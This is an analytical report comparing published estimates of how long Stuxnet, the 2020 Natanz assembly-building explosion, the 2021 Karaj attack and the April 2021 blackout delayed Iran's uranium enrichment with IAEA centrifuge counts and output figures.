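The number of installed machines took nine to ten months to recover, passing its November 2009 level by late August 2010. The number of enriching machines took 17 to 20 months. It was about 4,920 in June 2009, assuming that all 18 cascades of module A24 were running then, as they were that August. It had nearly recovered by early November 2010, at 4,816, and reached 5,184 the following February. Jones points out that the IAEA thought some of those 5,184 machines might not have been receiving gas, so full recovery may have come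 later.

To estimate the lost output, suppose that without the attack Iran would have kept 4,920 machines enriching throughout. Adding up the shortfall between one count and the next gives about 14,000 machine-months, roughly equivalent to 1,000 machines missing for 14 months:

14,000 machine-months / 4,920 machines ≈ 2.8 months of production

At 2010 output per machine, this is about 430 kilograms, a net delay of just under three months for a plant that would otherwise have stayed the same size. This calculation attributes every missing machine to Stuxnet, including those that would have been idle or broken anyway.

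The delay could be longer if sabotage also caused the poor output of 2009. If about 4,500 machines had run as well that year as they did in 2010, Iran would have made about 700 kilograms more. Attributing that whole shortfall to the worm would add between four and five months to the estimate, bringing it to seven or eight. But Iran was still starting up A26 in this period and had little experience of running so many centrifuges, and there is no good way to separate the effects of these problems from those of sabotage.

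### The halt of November 2010

Iran briefly stopped enriching in November 2010. On 16 November, inspectors found that no cascades were receiving gas. Iran told the IAEA that 28 cascades were running again by 22 November, compared with 29 earlier in the month. A senior American official confirmed to the Institute a press report that the centrifuges had suffered serious fluctuations. Iran gave no reason for the halt and denied that any equipment had been destroyed. Albright and colleagues thought Iran might have been dealing with damage or trying to clear the worm from its control systems, which it would have wanted to do soon after learning about it.

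At its output then, the plant lost about 26 kilograms in six days without production, less than 1 percent of what Iran had made by that point. It may have run poorly for more than six days. Between November and early February it made 423 kilograms, about 70 fewer than an average of 5,000 machines would have made at the earlier output per machine. Iran therefore lost about two weeks of production in the whole episode if the machine counts are right, and less if some of the machines counted as enriching weren't.

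### Testing the estimates

The American estimate of a year and a half to two years cannot be the delay in Iran's uranium stock by early 2011. Iran had produced 3,606 kilograms by 5 February 2011. If sabotage had delayed it by 18 months, Iran would otherwise have reached that total in early August 2009, when it actually had about 1,500 kilograms. Symantec found that the version of Stuxnet with the speed attack first infected Iranian organisations in June and July 2009, according to the Institute's report, as quoted by flyingpenguin. Iran would have had to make about 2,000 kilograms in the few weeks after those infections, more than it had made since the plant opened. Earlier sabotage could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to have kept the stock below half of what it would otherwise have been.

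The American officials' estimate is closest to the 17 to 20 months that the number of enriching centrifuges took to recover. The officials may have meant that recovery time, or they may have been guessing when Iran could have had a bomb. Nobody can check which, because their method is unpublished. The New York Times also dates the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges to an attack after the worm escaped in the summer of 2010. Such an attack is possible, since the number of installed machines fell by about 850 between August 2010 and February 2011, but the number of enriching machines rose by about 1,400 over the same months. The newspaper describes a dip in production in 2010, whereas the IAEA's figures show higher production throughout that year than in 2009.

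Langner's estimate of two years seems from his words to refer to the nuclear programme as a whole, in which case it can't be checked against the inspectors' figures. If it refers to uranium production, it has the same problem as the American estimate. Kaspersky's estimate of five years is much harder to defend. Five years after the losses of 2009 would be late 2014, and by 2013 Iran's total production was already more than four times what it had been when the losses began. The date Dagan gave for a bomb can't be used to measure Stuxnet's effect, because it depends on Iran deciding to build one.

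The Institute's conclusion holds up best because it separates the growth of the plant from the growth of the stock of enriched uranium. Lindsay's claim of a temporary slowdown is also defensible if it means that Iran produced less than it otherwise would have, though the quarterly rates don't show a decline. Jones was right that production in early 2011 was about 60 percent above the 2009 rate. That doesn't support his conclusion that Western action had not impeded Iran at all, because output might have risen further without an attack. The Cato Institute also goes too far in saying that Iran increased the number of operating centrifuges during the attack of 2009 and 2010. That number fell by over 1,100 between June 2009 and January 2010 and did not pass its earlier level until February 2011.

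Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb, kept falling throughout the Stuxnet attacks. Jones calculated in March 2011 that Iran could make 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in about 65 days by passing its stock through the Natanz cascades twice, much faster than the six months to a year that Albright and Stricker had reported shortly before. Iran had too little uranium to do this in late October 2009, when it had made only 1,763 kilograms of low-enriched hexafluoride. Jones's method requires about 2,750 kilograms if a country has no 20 percent uranium, and Iran passed that amount in the summer of 2010. It had also begun enriching to nearly 20 percent at the pilot plant on 9 February 2010, within weeks of the inspectors finding the 11 disconnected cascades.

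### The case for a longer delay

The best evidence for a delay of two years is that the underground plant stopped growing. It had 53 cascades in November 2009 and 54 in November 2011, whereas before the losses Iran had been adding about one a month. Iran planned 144 cascades in one hall alone, and by May 2010 it was preparing five more units there but had installed no centrifuges in them. If the worm caused this standstill, it delayed the growth of Iran's capacity by about two years, even though production from the existing machines kept rising.

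A shortage of materials could explain why losing 1,000 machines had so large an effect. If Albright and Stricker were right that Iran could build only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s, then without the losses blamed on the worm it would have had enough material for another 2,000 to 5,000. The losses would have used up between a fifth and a half of that remaining supply. The number of installed machines fell from 8,856 in August 2010 to about 8,000 six months later, which is consistent with a shortage.

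Diagnosis also took time, and engineers who did not know why their machines had failed had good reason not to restart them. In late May 2010, seven of A26's cascades were under vacuum without gas and five more still had disconnected machines. At the end of August, six were still not even under vacuum. The Institute, quoted in Iran Times, thought Iran must have felt more exposed once it learned the cause, and less sure of the goods its smugglers bought. An official at a Western intelligence agency told the Institute that Iran would hesitate to build another secret plant because outsiders knew so much about Natanz.

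This is a serious argument, but Iran was not short of installed machines. In early November 2010, about 3,600 of the centrifuges in its halls were not enriching. Over the following year it raised the number of cascades receiving gas from 29 to 37 without adding many new ones. Installing more centrifuges would have done little for production while so many stood idle. If engineers could not run the idle machines because they had not yet found the fault, the delay came from the time needed to diagnose it and ended when they started the machines. The centrifuges may instead have been idle because they were of poor quality, in which case Stuxnet did not cause the delay.

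A shortage of materials would have made the lost centrifuges hard to replace, yet Warrick reports that hundreds of new ones arrived despite the sanctions. At the late-2009 pace of about 150 a month, replacing 1,000 would take six to seven months, which is a reasonable estimate of how far the losses alone set back the plant's expansion. Other causes must explain the rest of the two-year standstill. Sanctions became stricter in June 2010, and by early 2011 Iran planned to install full cascades of two advanced models at the pilot plant, which gave it less reason to use scarce materials on IR-1s. The worm may have contributed to both Iran's caution and the shortages, but nobody has shown how much.

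The effect on confidence is the hardest to judge. Iran's public actions did not suggest that it had lost confidence. In July 2010 it connected a second cascade to its 20 percent production, and the next month Salehi announced that construction of another enrichment plant would begin by about March 2011. But announcements are weak evidence, and engineers can be worried while their superiors are not. In November 2010 Iran cut the number of production cascades planned at Fordow, its other enrichment site, from 16 to 12, but the Institute linked that change to Western intelligence's discovery of the site.

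### Whether Stuxnet helped Iran

Barzashka went further than the other sceptics and argued that the worm may have left Iran better off. Her argument has four steps:

1. The IAEA's physical inventories are the most credible evidence, and by that evidence the plant's performance improved every year, including during the attack. Growth might have been faster without the worm, but there was no setback.
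2. The attack came at the wrong time. Firstpost quotes her as writing that it could have bought valuable time if Iran had already begun making weapon-grade uranium. In 2009 Iran had not.
3. Once Iran knew about the worm, it also knew about weaknesses that it might otherwise have missed. It became more careful, which made later cyber attacks harder.
4. Other governments meanwhile believed that the programme had suffered a major setback, and this allowed Iran to make progress with less attention.

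She concluded, in a passage that Datamation quotes, that Stuxnet was "of net benefit to Iran" if its government wanted a bomb or the ability to build one.

Her reading of the production data is sound, but the inventories are also consistent with a few months of lost production. By "no setback" she means that performance did not fall, and she accepts that it might have risen faster without the worm. The worm was a net benefit to Iran only if the gains from better security and less attention were worth more than those months, and she can't measure those gains from the inventories.

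The argument about timing is stronger, because an attacker who uses a weapon early may not have it when it matters most. But Stuxnet would have been badly suited to stopping a rush for a bomb. Jones estimates that the rush would take 65 days, with only 12 for the final step to weapon-grade uranium, while the speed attack waited about 27 days between bursts. An attacker could have saved the more destructive valve attack for such a moment, but Iran later changed its cascades in a way that would have made the code useless, so keeping the worm in reserve was also risky.

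Iran very likely improved its computer security after 2010, but it had been preparing for attacks on Natanz well before then. In October 2009 it told the IAEA that it had chosen the Fordow site in 2007 so that enrichment could continue if someone attacked Natanz. Iran learned from the worm about a particular route into its control systems. It is hard to say how much this helped, but it did not keep saboteurs out of Natanz in 2020 and 2021.

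The claim about reduced attention is the weakest part of the argument. The IAEA published Iran's production figures every quarter, and by March 2011 both the Institute and Jones had publicly pointed out that the stock was still growing. Some politicians and newspaper readers may have believed that the danger had receded. Governments that followed Iran closely had no reason to believe this, and the dispute within Israeli intelligence in early 2011 suggests that not all of them did.

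The timing counts against the Cato Institute's related claim that the attack may have spurred Iran to raise its output. Output had already jumped by the end of January 2010, when, according to the Institute, Iran was unlikely to know what was breaking its centrifuges. Iran also began enriching to 20 percent before the worm became public, and said it needed fuel for a research reactor. It may have wanted to show that pressure would not work, as the Iran analyst Trita Parsi concluded from interviews with Iranian officials, but in early 2010 that pressure came mainly from sanctions and threats of military action.

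## The July 2020 explosion at the centrifuge assembly building

At about two in the morning on 2 July 2020, an explosion and fire wrecked the main hall of the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center, the above-ground workshop at Natanz where technicians assembled advanced centrifuges. Stuxnet had broken centrifuges in the enrichment halls, but the explosion left the machines there running. Iran lost the building where it had planned to make new centrifuges in large numbers, and forecasts of the delay ranged from months to two years. The IAEA's centrifuge counts support a delay of about a year for one important model, the IR-6. By the same counts, Iran also filled eight underground cascades with older advanced models within eleven months.

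### What the building did

The rotor is the most important part of a centrifuge. Technicians build the rotor of an advanced model by joining thin tubes with flexible sleeves called bellows, and it has to be almost perfectly balanced. Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020), in *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, say the main hall was for this work and call the building critical to the mass production of advanced centrifuges. An annex was meant for motors and other electrical parts. The tubes and bellows came from elsewhere, including a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran.

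Sarah Burkhard of the Institute said in VOA's *Setback for Iran’s Nuclear Program After Mystery Fire at Centrifuge Assembly Site* (2020) that Iran started building the centre in 2012 and could not begin work there until 2018. She had studied a June 2018 Iranian television tour of the site, which showed very clean rooms and what looked like new machinery. The equipment was for precise measurement, because the centrifuges in a cascade need to be as close to identical as possible. Burkhard thought Iran would struggle to replace it, since international export controls probably covered the components. The Institute knew of no similar workshop in Iran.

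Those six years are a poor guide to how long a replacement would take. The 2015 nuclear deal came halfway through construction and restricted advanced centrifuges, so Iran may have had little reason to hurry. According to the Arms Control Association, an Iranian spokesman said the same restrictions had kept the building from operating at full capacity before the explosion. Much of the lost capacity was therefore not yet in use.

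### The damage and who caused it

Iran at first played the event down. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for its atomic energy organisation, said an "incident" had done some damage to a workshop under construction. The organisation's own photograph showed charred roof panels, cracked walls and doors torn from their hinges. Satellite images from 4 and 5 July showed more severe damage. Albright and colleagues judged the damage to the main hall "likely irreparable" and saw a possible crater at the building's northwest corner, which pointed to a single large detonation. Within days Kamalvandi acknowledged that the explosion had destroyed or damaged advanced equipment and precision measuring devices in the building.

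The case for sabotage is good. Albright told the New York Times that assembling centrifuges involves few flammable liquids and is unlikely to be dangerous. *Iran Admits Serious Damage to Natanz Nuclear Site, Setting Back Program* (Fassihi, Pérez-Peña and Bergman, 2020) cited a Middle Eastern intelligence officer and a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who both blamed a bomb. On 7 July an Iranian news outlet with ties to the country's Supreme National Security Council called the explosion a deliberate attack. Ali Akbar Salehi, again head of the atomic energy organisation, told parliament that the council had identified the cause but was withholding it for security reasons.

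The evidence about who caused the explosion is weaker. A group calling itself Cheetahs of the Homeland claimed responsibility, but the Arms Control Association could not tell whether the claim was true. News reports widely attributed the explosion to Israel, and The Jerusalem Post (2021) repeated an attribution to the Mossad. Israeli officials neither confirmed nor denied involvement. Foreign minister Gabi Ashkenazi reportedly said, when asked about the explosion, that Israel's actions in Iran were "better left unsaid". His remark is a strong hint of Israeli involvement, but no public physical evidence ties the explosion to a particular state.

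### What the forecasts were about

Iranian officials told the New York Times that the explosion had set the nuclear programme back by months. Israeli defence officials and nuclear experts estimated a delay of one to two years to the advanced centrifuge programme, according to The Jerusalem Post. In *Did Iran Suffer a Nuclear Setback?*, Takeyh estimated that Iran would bring thousands of advanced centrifuges into use up to two years later than it otherwise would have. None of these forecasts covered how much enriched uranium Iran would produce in the meantime.

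Iranian officials wanted their estimates of the delay to make Iran look unharmed, and Israeli officials wanted theirs to make the operation, if it was Israel's, look worthwhile. Outside experts mostly reasoned from the damage and the time the building had taken to construct, but they disagreed about how much Iran depended on it. Takeyh noted that Natanz was the main centre for mass production but not the only maker of advanced centrifuges, since engineers at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran were designing the most advanced model. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA official, told The Jerusalem Post in March 2021 that the loss had delayed the IR-6 in particular. He also thought Iran probably still had the key equipment for assembling centrifuges, because it did not usually keep such capabilities in one place.

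### What the inspectors counted

Before the explosion, all of Natanz's advanced centrifuges were in the pilot plant. On 1 June 2020, the IAEA found 164 IR-4s, 164 IR-2ms and 135 IR-6s enriching uranium there in three large cascades, along with about a hundred machines in smaller test groups. The table shows the large cascades of these models in the agency's later reports, as well as Iran's total stock of enriched uranium, measured by weight of uranium and including material produced at Fordow.

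| Date | Machines enriching in the pilot plant's large cascades | Advanced cascades installed underground | Advanced cascades enriching underground | Enriched uranium stock (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2020 | 463 | 0 | 0 | 1,572 |
| Late August 2020 | 440 | 0 | 0 | 2,105 |
| Mid-November 2020 | 262 | 1 | 1 | 2,443 |
| Late February 2021 | 252 | 4 | 2 | 2,968 |
| Late May 2021 | 294 | 8 | 5 | 3,241 (estimate) |
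| Late August 2021 | – | 8 | 7 | – |

Each underground cascade has about 174 machines. The stock figures date from up to two weeks before the machine counts.

On 20 July 2020, less than three weeks after the explosion, Iran told the IAEA that it would move the three large cascades from the pilot plant to the underground halls. It then said it would instead install equivalent cascades underground and shut down the old ones only when the new ones worked. The IAEA found that workers had laid the main piping by 2 September. It reported that two months later Iran had gone back to moving the existing machines. A shortage of new centrifuges would explain the reversal, but the IAEA recorded no reason for it.

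Workers had dismantled the IR-2m cascade in the pilot plant by 27 September and installed one in the underground plant by 11 October. The IAEA (2020) reported that the underground cascade received its first gas on 14 November. Over the same period, the IR-6 cascade in the pilot plant shrank from 135 machines to 110. In mid-November, the large cascades in the two plants had a total of 436 advanced machines enriching uranium, 27 fewer than before the explosion.

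Growth resumed that winter. Iran announced three more underground cascades of IR-2ms in December, and the first began enriching on 30 January 2021. According to the IAEA, about 600 advanced machines were then working in the large cascades at the two plants, compared with 463 the previous June. By this measure, recovery took seven months. On 7 March the IAEA (2021) counted 522 IR-2ms enriching underground, and by the end of the month Iran was feeding gas to four cascades of IR-2ms and one of IR-4s, about 870 machines in total.

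That count contradicts part of a March 2021 report in The Jerusalem Post. Israeli defence officials indicated that Iran's numbers were far below where they would have been without the explosion and that its centrifuges were "much less advanced" than in July 2020. The second claim is wrong about the machines in use, because Iran had a larger number of advanced centrifuges enriching uranium than before the explosion, and they were underground. The claim could still be right about Iran's ability to make more of them.

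Between early March and late May, a period that includes the April blackout, Iran added three more advanced cascades. On 25 August, the IAEA found seven of the eight enriching. By Iran Watch's ratings, these seven could do more separative work than the 29 IR-1 cascades running beside them:

7 × 174 × 4 ≈ 4,900 units a year

29 × 169 × 0.8 ≈ 3,900 units a year

The explosion had little visible effect on the uranium stock, which grew steadily. The stock rose by 551 kilograms in the quarter before the explosion and by 534 in the quarter that included it. From late August to mid-February it grew by about 150 kilograms a month, down from about 170 over the summer. Part of that small drop probably came from moving the IR-2m cascade, which produced nothing for at least six weeks. From January, Iran was also using some of its 5 percent enriched uranium to make 20 percent. Breakout time did not lengthen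 either. In September 2020 the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program Remains on Steady Trajectory* (2020) put it at three to four months, compared with twelve when Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal.

### Where the new machines came from

The totals obscure a large difference between centrifuge models. The counts below also include the machines in test groups and, for May 2021, ten IR-6s at Fordow.

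| Model | June 2020 | Late May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | 165 | 1,078 |
| IR-4 | 186 | 490 |
| IR-6 | 168 | 209 |

Most of the growth was in IR-2ms, and Iran probably did not have to make many of them. It had installed about 1,000 in the underground plant before the 2015 deal and had stored them under the deal's terms, which is nearly enough for the six cascades it filled in 2020 and 2021. If Iran did draw on that stock, its quick recovery is better evidence of its reserves than of its capacity to make centrifuges. Langner thought the same about how Iran replaced the IR-1s that Stuxnet broke.

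The IR-4s are harder to explain this way. Albright told The Jerusalem Post in March 2021 that the first underground cascade came from existing machines or very limited new production, and that Iran had not restored mass production. By late May, Iran had added a second cascade and its total number of IR-4s had risen by about 300. Unless all of these had been in storage, Iran must have found somewhere else to assemble several hundred centrifuges.

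The clearest sign of a bottleneck is the small number of IR-6s, the most productive of the three models. Iran aimed to have 1,000 of them working by December 2021, according to the Institute's translators, though some reports put the deadline in March. In late May it had about a fifth of that. Inspectors had seen workers installing an IR-6 cascade underground in February 2021, but the IAEA reported in May that installation of the plant's single planned IR-6 cascade had not begun, and it still had not begun in August. Iran may have sent the first machines to the pilot plant, where the number of IR-6s in the large cascade rose from 133 to 164. It had also planned two IR-6 cascades at Fordow and had installed ten machines there by late May.

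Test records give some further support. Technicians spin centrifuges without gas to check them, so the number on test roughly indicates how many new ones are arriving. In the quarter before the explosion, inspectors saw up to ten IR-6s on test at once. The September and November 2020 reports mention only IR-4 tests, and in February 2021 the IAEA recorded three IR-6s on test at a time. By then Iran had started using another workshop at Natanz for such tests. These numbers are small and would include some research tests, so they can't establish a production rate.

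### The attack on the Karaj workshop

Inspectors confirmed throughout the autumn and winter of 2020 that Iran was still making rotor tubes, so for a time it could presumably produce more parts than it could assemble. On 23 June 2021 an attack also hit parts production, damaging the component workshop at Karaj, one of the places that made the tubes.

Iran first said it had foiled the sabotage. But Bloomberg (2021) reported that satellite pictures published by The Intel Lab, an Israeli firm, showed pieces of the roof missing. Nobody claimed the attack. According to Israel National News, officials told the New York Times that the factory had been on a list of targets Israel gave the Trump administration in early 2020. That suggests a motive and some planning but does not show who carried out the attack.

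The IAEA had four cameras in the workshop. Iran removed them all after the attack and did not let inspectors see them until 4 September. One was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Karimi and Debre (2021) reported in *Iran's Nuclear Chief Admits Removal Of Damaged IAEA Cameras* that Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor, explained the removal by saying the cameras were unnecessary because other countries were not keeping to the nuclear deal. His reason had nothing to do with the damage, so Iran seems to have used the attack to end monitoring it no longer wanted.

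On 12 September Iran agreed to let IAEA inspectors service their equipment. They did so from 20 to 22 September everywhere except Karaj. Iran refused them entry there on 26 September, so the IAEA could not install new cameras or confirm that production was still stopped. The outage at Karaj may therefore have lasted three months or much less. Iran later moved the work to other sites.

The attack's effect on the number of centrifuges is just as uncertain. The underground plant had eight advanced cascades a month before the attack and eight two months after it. A shortage of parts could explain the lack of growth, but so could the earlier loss of the assembly building, and Iran was also restarting cascades in those months after the April blackout.

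The damage to the IAEA's monitoring record is much clearer. Inspectors had been unable to view their cameras' recordings at Karaj since February 2021, but the cameras had kept running, and the IAEA hoped to recover the data later. The missing recordings and the months without cameras left the agency unsure how many rotor tubes Iran had made.

### Moving underground

In September 2020 Salehi said that Iran had begun building a new hall for making centrifuges in "the heart of the mountains" near Natanz. The Arms Control Association interpreted this as a direct response to the explosion, and warned that sabotage tends to push such work into places that are harder to attack. Iran was also moving its centrifuge research to a separate part of the underground plant, where workers had laid piping for 18 research cascades by February 2021, though the IAEA saw only limited further progress by May.

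Sources told The Jerusalem Post that working underground is awkward and slows nearly everything down. That is plausible during construction and would add to the delay. But the slowdown ends once a hall is finished, and Iran then has a better-protected site. The assembly building had been an exposed target with no known equivalent, and an attacker could not count on finding another like it.

The same newspaper reported that the explosion was also meant as a public warning against going beyond certain limits. If so, it had little visible effect. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent at Fordow in January 2021 and to 60 percent at the pilot plant in April, though it might have gone further without the warning.

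### How long the delay was

A delay of one to two years is defensible for the IR-6 and for mass production, but wrong for advanced centrifuges in general. Nearly fourteen months after the explosion, Iran had no IR-6 cascade in the underground plant and was far from its target of 1,000 machines. The lower end of the forecast therefore looks about right for the IR-6, as Heinonen expected, although the later attacks may have contributed to the delay. The IR-2m was not delayed that long. For Iran's advanced centrifuges as a whole, the Iranian officials' estimate of "months" was closer than the Israeli one, because the number enriching had passed its earlier level after seven months.

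The effect of that delay depends on how fast Iran would otherwise have built centrifuges. In June 2020 it had about 570 advanced centrifuges of all kinds at the pilot plant. Even if the assembly building had produced all of them in the two years since it opened, it would have made fewer than 300 a year. At that rate, a year of lost production would amount to less than two cascades.

Iran later expanded much faster. By late May 2025 the underground plant had 101 cascades. If the only IR-1 cascades Iran had added were the six it was planning in 2021, about 65 of the 101 were advanced, compared with eight in August 2021. That is an average of about 15 new advanced cascades a year. If the explosion delayed this whole expansion by a year, Iran had some 2,600 fewer machines at any given date than it would otherwise have had. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker trying to prevent a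 large plant, but it assumes that Iran would have started expanding in 2020 if it had had the building. Iran announced its first additional underground cascades only in December 2020, so the loss of the building may have delayed little that Iran was trying to do in the first five months.

The production figures don't help in choosing between these two estimates. The building assembled centrifuges for future cascades, so its loss would reduce uranium production only later, when other causes could also have affected it. Losing a factory that makes AI chips for computers not yet built would have a similarly delayed effect. The 2025 count shows that Iran's loss of assembly capacity was temporary, since it could not have installed so many advanced cascades without making centrifuges in large numbers again. Nobody outside Iran can date that recovery closely, because inspectors had lost track of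 parts and spares in February 2021.

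## The April 2021 blackout in the underground enrichment halls

On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power to the underground halls at Natanz, where Iran had been feeding gas to 35 cascades. Six weeks later it was feeding only 20. Intelligence officials expected Iran to need at least nine months to restore production. By the IAEA's counts it took about half that time, and by late August the plant probably had more capacity than before the explosion. Iran had meanwhile begun enriching uranium to 60 percent, which it presented as a response to the attack.

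### How a power cut breaks centrifuges

Natanz has its own electricity grid and an emergency supply. *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage* (Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman, 2021) cites unnamed Israeli and American intelligence officials who said that an explosion arranged by Israel had destroyed the internal power system feeding the underground centrifuges. Israel neither confirmed nor denied this. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the emergency supply had also failed and the whole complex had lost power.

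Israeli media called the blackout a cyberattack but gave no supporting details. The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* raised the possibility that explosives destroyed the main power supply and malicious code disabled the backup. This is feasible, since an American government laboratory wrecked a 27-ton generator with 21 lines of code in 2007, but there is little evidence that it happened at Natanz.

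David Albright told The Intercept that he thought the real target was the centrifuges. Power is easy to restore even after an explosion damages electrical equipment, so a blackout alone would not stop enrichment for long. When outside power stops, an emergency supply normally takes over immediately and keeps the rotors spinning. If that supply also fails, the frequency converters can no longer control the motors. Operators normally slow an IR-1 centrifuge to a stop in steps, letting it settle at each one. Without those pauses, the shaking rotor can scrape against its casing, which is only a few millimetres away, and break apart.

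An attacker therefore has to disable the main and backup power supplies at once. Albright noted that the backup was deep inside the plant. Restoring the electricity afterward does not undo the damage.

Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA official, thought replacing a transformer or generator would take only a few weeks. He expected the cascades to take longer, because a rotor that scrapes its casing produces metal dust and fragments. This debris can get into the shared pipes and break more centrifuges, and the pipes are so narrow that workers would have to replace them instead of cleaning them. If the explosion had also damaged the frequency converters, Iran would need replacements, and Heinonen did not know how many it had in stock.

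A power-supply failure reported at Natanz in 2006 would be a precedent for this kind of damage, but it is of little help in estimating what would happen to 30 cascades in a large hall. It came before the underground plant began operating in 2007, so it could have affected only a few machines by later standards.

### The first estimates

The nine-month estimate came from the intelligence officials quoted by the New York Times, who said Iran could need at least that long to restore Natanz's enriched uranium production to its previous level. Other outlets repeated the figure less carefully. Punja's *Power failure disrupts Iranian uranium enrichment activity at Natanz, sabotage suspected* gave it as "up to nine months", which turns a minimum into a maximum. The officials had the same reason to make the operation look successful as those who talked about Stuxnet.

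Iranian officials played the damage down. Kamalvandi first said there was none, then said from a hospital bed that a small explosion had damaged areas that workers could repair quickly. He had fallen about seven metres into a hole while visiting the site, which Heinonen took as a sign of heavy damage in some places. Ali Akbar Salehi, head of the atomic energy organisation, said that enrichment had not stopped and that the attack had damaged only IR-1s, but an Iranian politician reportedly spoke of several thousand damaged machines. The officials need not have been dishonest when they changed their account, since a broken centrifuge can look intact until someone opens the casing.

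Blaise Misztal and Jonathan Ruhe of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington research group, estimated that the blast had taken about 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges offline and lengthened Iran's breakout time by almost two months. They pieced together the centrifuge count from news reports, according to JNS's *Natanz blast ‘likely took 5,000 centrifuges offline’*. They believed that the IR-1s were in one hall and the advanced centrifuges in another, which seemed undamaged.

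Their figure is nearly the whole IR-1 fleet, since inspectors had counted 5,060 in use on 3 April. IR-1s made up 85 percent of the centrifuges enriching underground but, by Iran Watch's ratings, only about 54 percent of the capacity. It is plausible that 5,000 machines were offline in the first hours, but this does not mean that the attack broke them all.

### What the inspectors found

The table shows how many cascades Iran was feeding with gas in the underground plant. The first row comes from an IAEA update written just after the attack, and the others from the agency's quarterly reports. The capacity figures use Iran Watch's ratings for each centrifuge model.

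| Date in 2021 | IR-1 cascades fed | IR-2m cascades fed | IR-4 cascades fed | Capacity in use (SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 30 | 4 | 1 | 7,500 |
| 24 May | 15 | 3 | 2 | 5,500 |
| 25 August | 29 | 5 | 2 | 8,800 |
| 13 November | 28 | 6 | 2 | 9,300 |

Power returned quickly to at least part of the plant. The day after the explosion, Salehi said that some areas were running on emergency electricity. On 21 April the IAEA found 38 cascades installed underground, "of which a number were being used", but it did not say how many.

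Inspectors could also see less of the halls than before. The IAEA (2021) reported that Iran had kept them out of the area between the cascades for a limited period, citing safety and security. By November, the two sides had agreed on a temporary alternative way to check the cascades (IAEA, 2021). An installed cascade may therefore have contained many broken machines, so the number of cascades receiving gas is a more useful figure than the number installed.

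### Recovery of the IR-1s and of total capacity

Six weeks after the attack, half of the IR-1 cascades were still without gas. By 25 August, four and a half months after the attack, Iran was feeding 29 of the original 30. In November it was feeding 28 and had installed a thirty-first. Cascades can be out of use for ordinary reasons, so the difference between 28 and 30 means little. None of these counts shows every IR-1 cascade running again, so the nine-month claim could still be right if that is what recovery means, but almost all the cascades were back in half that time.

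Total capacity recovered sooner because Iran was also starting advanced cascades. By 25 August it had one fewer IR-1 cascade in use than before the attack and two more advanced ones, which would more than make up for the missing IR-1 cascade even if they performed far below specification. If cascades came back at a steady rate between the May and August counts, capacity passed its pre-attack level around 20 July, a little over three months after the explosion.

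In the Institute's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) also estimated that Iran's total capacity, including Fordow and the pilot plant, rose from about 9,300 SWU a year in late May to 11,700 in late August. They put it at 12,400 in their November edition.

Heinonen had suggested that Iran could instead abandon the damaged cascades and install about 1,500 IR-2ms in an empty part of the hall. He thought this would restore the lost capacity within six months if Iran had everything it needed. Foreign minister Mohammad Javad Zarif also promised that Iran would replace the IR-1s with more advanced machines. But in 2021 Iran mostly put the IR-1 cascades back to work rather than replacing them, and continued with advanced cascades it had already planned.

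### Output

The officials' claim was about production, so output is the fairest test of it. The IAEA reported that the underground plant made 335.7 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 5 percent between 16 February and 21 May, a period that includes 54 days before the attack and 41 from the attack onwards. Even if the plant had made nothing at all after the explosion, its average before it would have been:

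335.7 kilograms / 54 days ≈ 6.2 kilograms a day

The true figure was lower, since some cascades were running again in April. The June 2021 edition of the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* estimated that output had dropped by at least half. If it dropped by exactly half, Iran was producing about 4.5 kilograms a day before the attack and 2.3 after it. By 21 May Iran had therefore lost three to six weeks of production.

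From 22 May to 27 August the plant averaged 7.6 kilograms a day, but this figure overstates the recovery. In June and July Iran alternated between natural uranium and uranium already enriched up to 2 percent, which needs less work to reach 5 percent, so the same centrifuges make more product from it. Iran's total uranium stock fell by about 800 kilograms that summer because it used 2,090 kilograms of this partly enriched hexafluoride from its reserves to compensate for lost capacity, not as a direct result of the attack. Its stock of 5 percent uranium stayed level, even though it was feeding some of that into the cascades making 20 and 60 percent.

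The autumn figures allow a cleaner comparison because Iran fed the plant only natural uranium from 28 August to 5 November. It made 501.4 kilograms in that period, or about 7.2 a day. The rate just before the attack was probably up to a fifth above the average for the preceding weeks, because Iran had started new cascades in March. Even so, that rate would have been only about 5.3 kilograms a day if output fell by half after the attack. Production therefore recovered within seven months at the latest, and probably within five, sooner than the estimate of at least nine months.

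### Breakout time

Breakout time recovered fastest, and it may have exceeded its February level for no more than a few weeks. The Institute estimated it after each quarterly IAEA report, using assumptions meant to give the shortest plausible time. In February, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) put it at 3.1 months. In June, the Institute estimated 2.3 months, compared with 1.75 if there had been no explosion. The Institute called this a one-month delay, but its figures differ by about 17 days. It also warned that the true breakout time after the attack might be longer.

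JINSA's estimate of almost two months assumed that nearly all the IR-1s were out of use. That may have been right in mid-April, but half of them were receiving gas by late May. JINSA also thought the attack had cancelled out Iran's expansion since November 2020. By Iran Watch's ratings, the five advanced cascades Iran had started in that time added about 3,500 SWU a year, while the IR-1 cascades still idle in late May accounted for only about 2,000.

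Breakout time fell even while the plant was damaged because Iran was adding to its stock of 20 percent uranium at Fordow, which the attack did not damage. Fordow made about 0.44 kilograms a day in the spring and again over the summer. Albright and colleagues estimated breakout time at about one month in September, including two weeks to set up, and at three weeks in November. For a few months at most, a rush for a bomb would have taken longer than it would have without the attack.

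### Delay to the expansion

A better case for a longer delay is that the attack interrupted Iran's expansion of enrichment. In March Iran had started three advanced cascades, and by 21 April it had installed three more. At the March pace, all eight would have been running by about mid-May. Iran reached eight sometime between 25 August and 13 November, a delay of three to six months.

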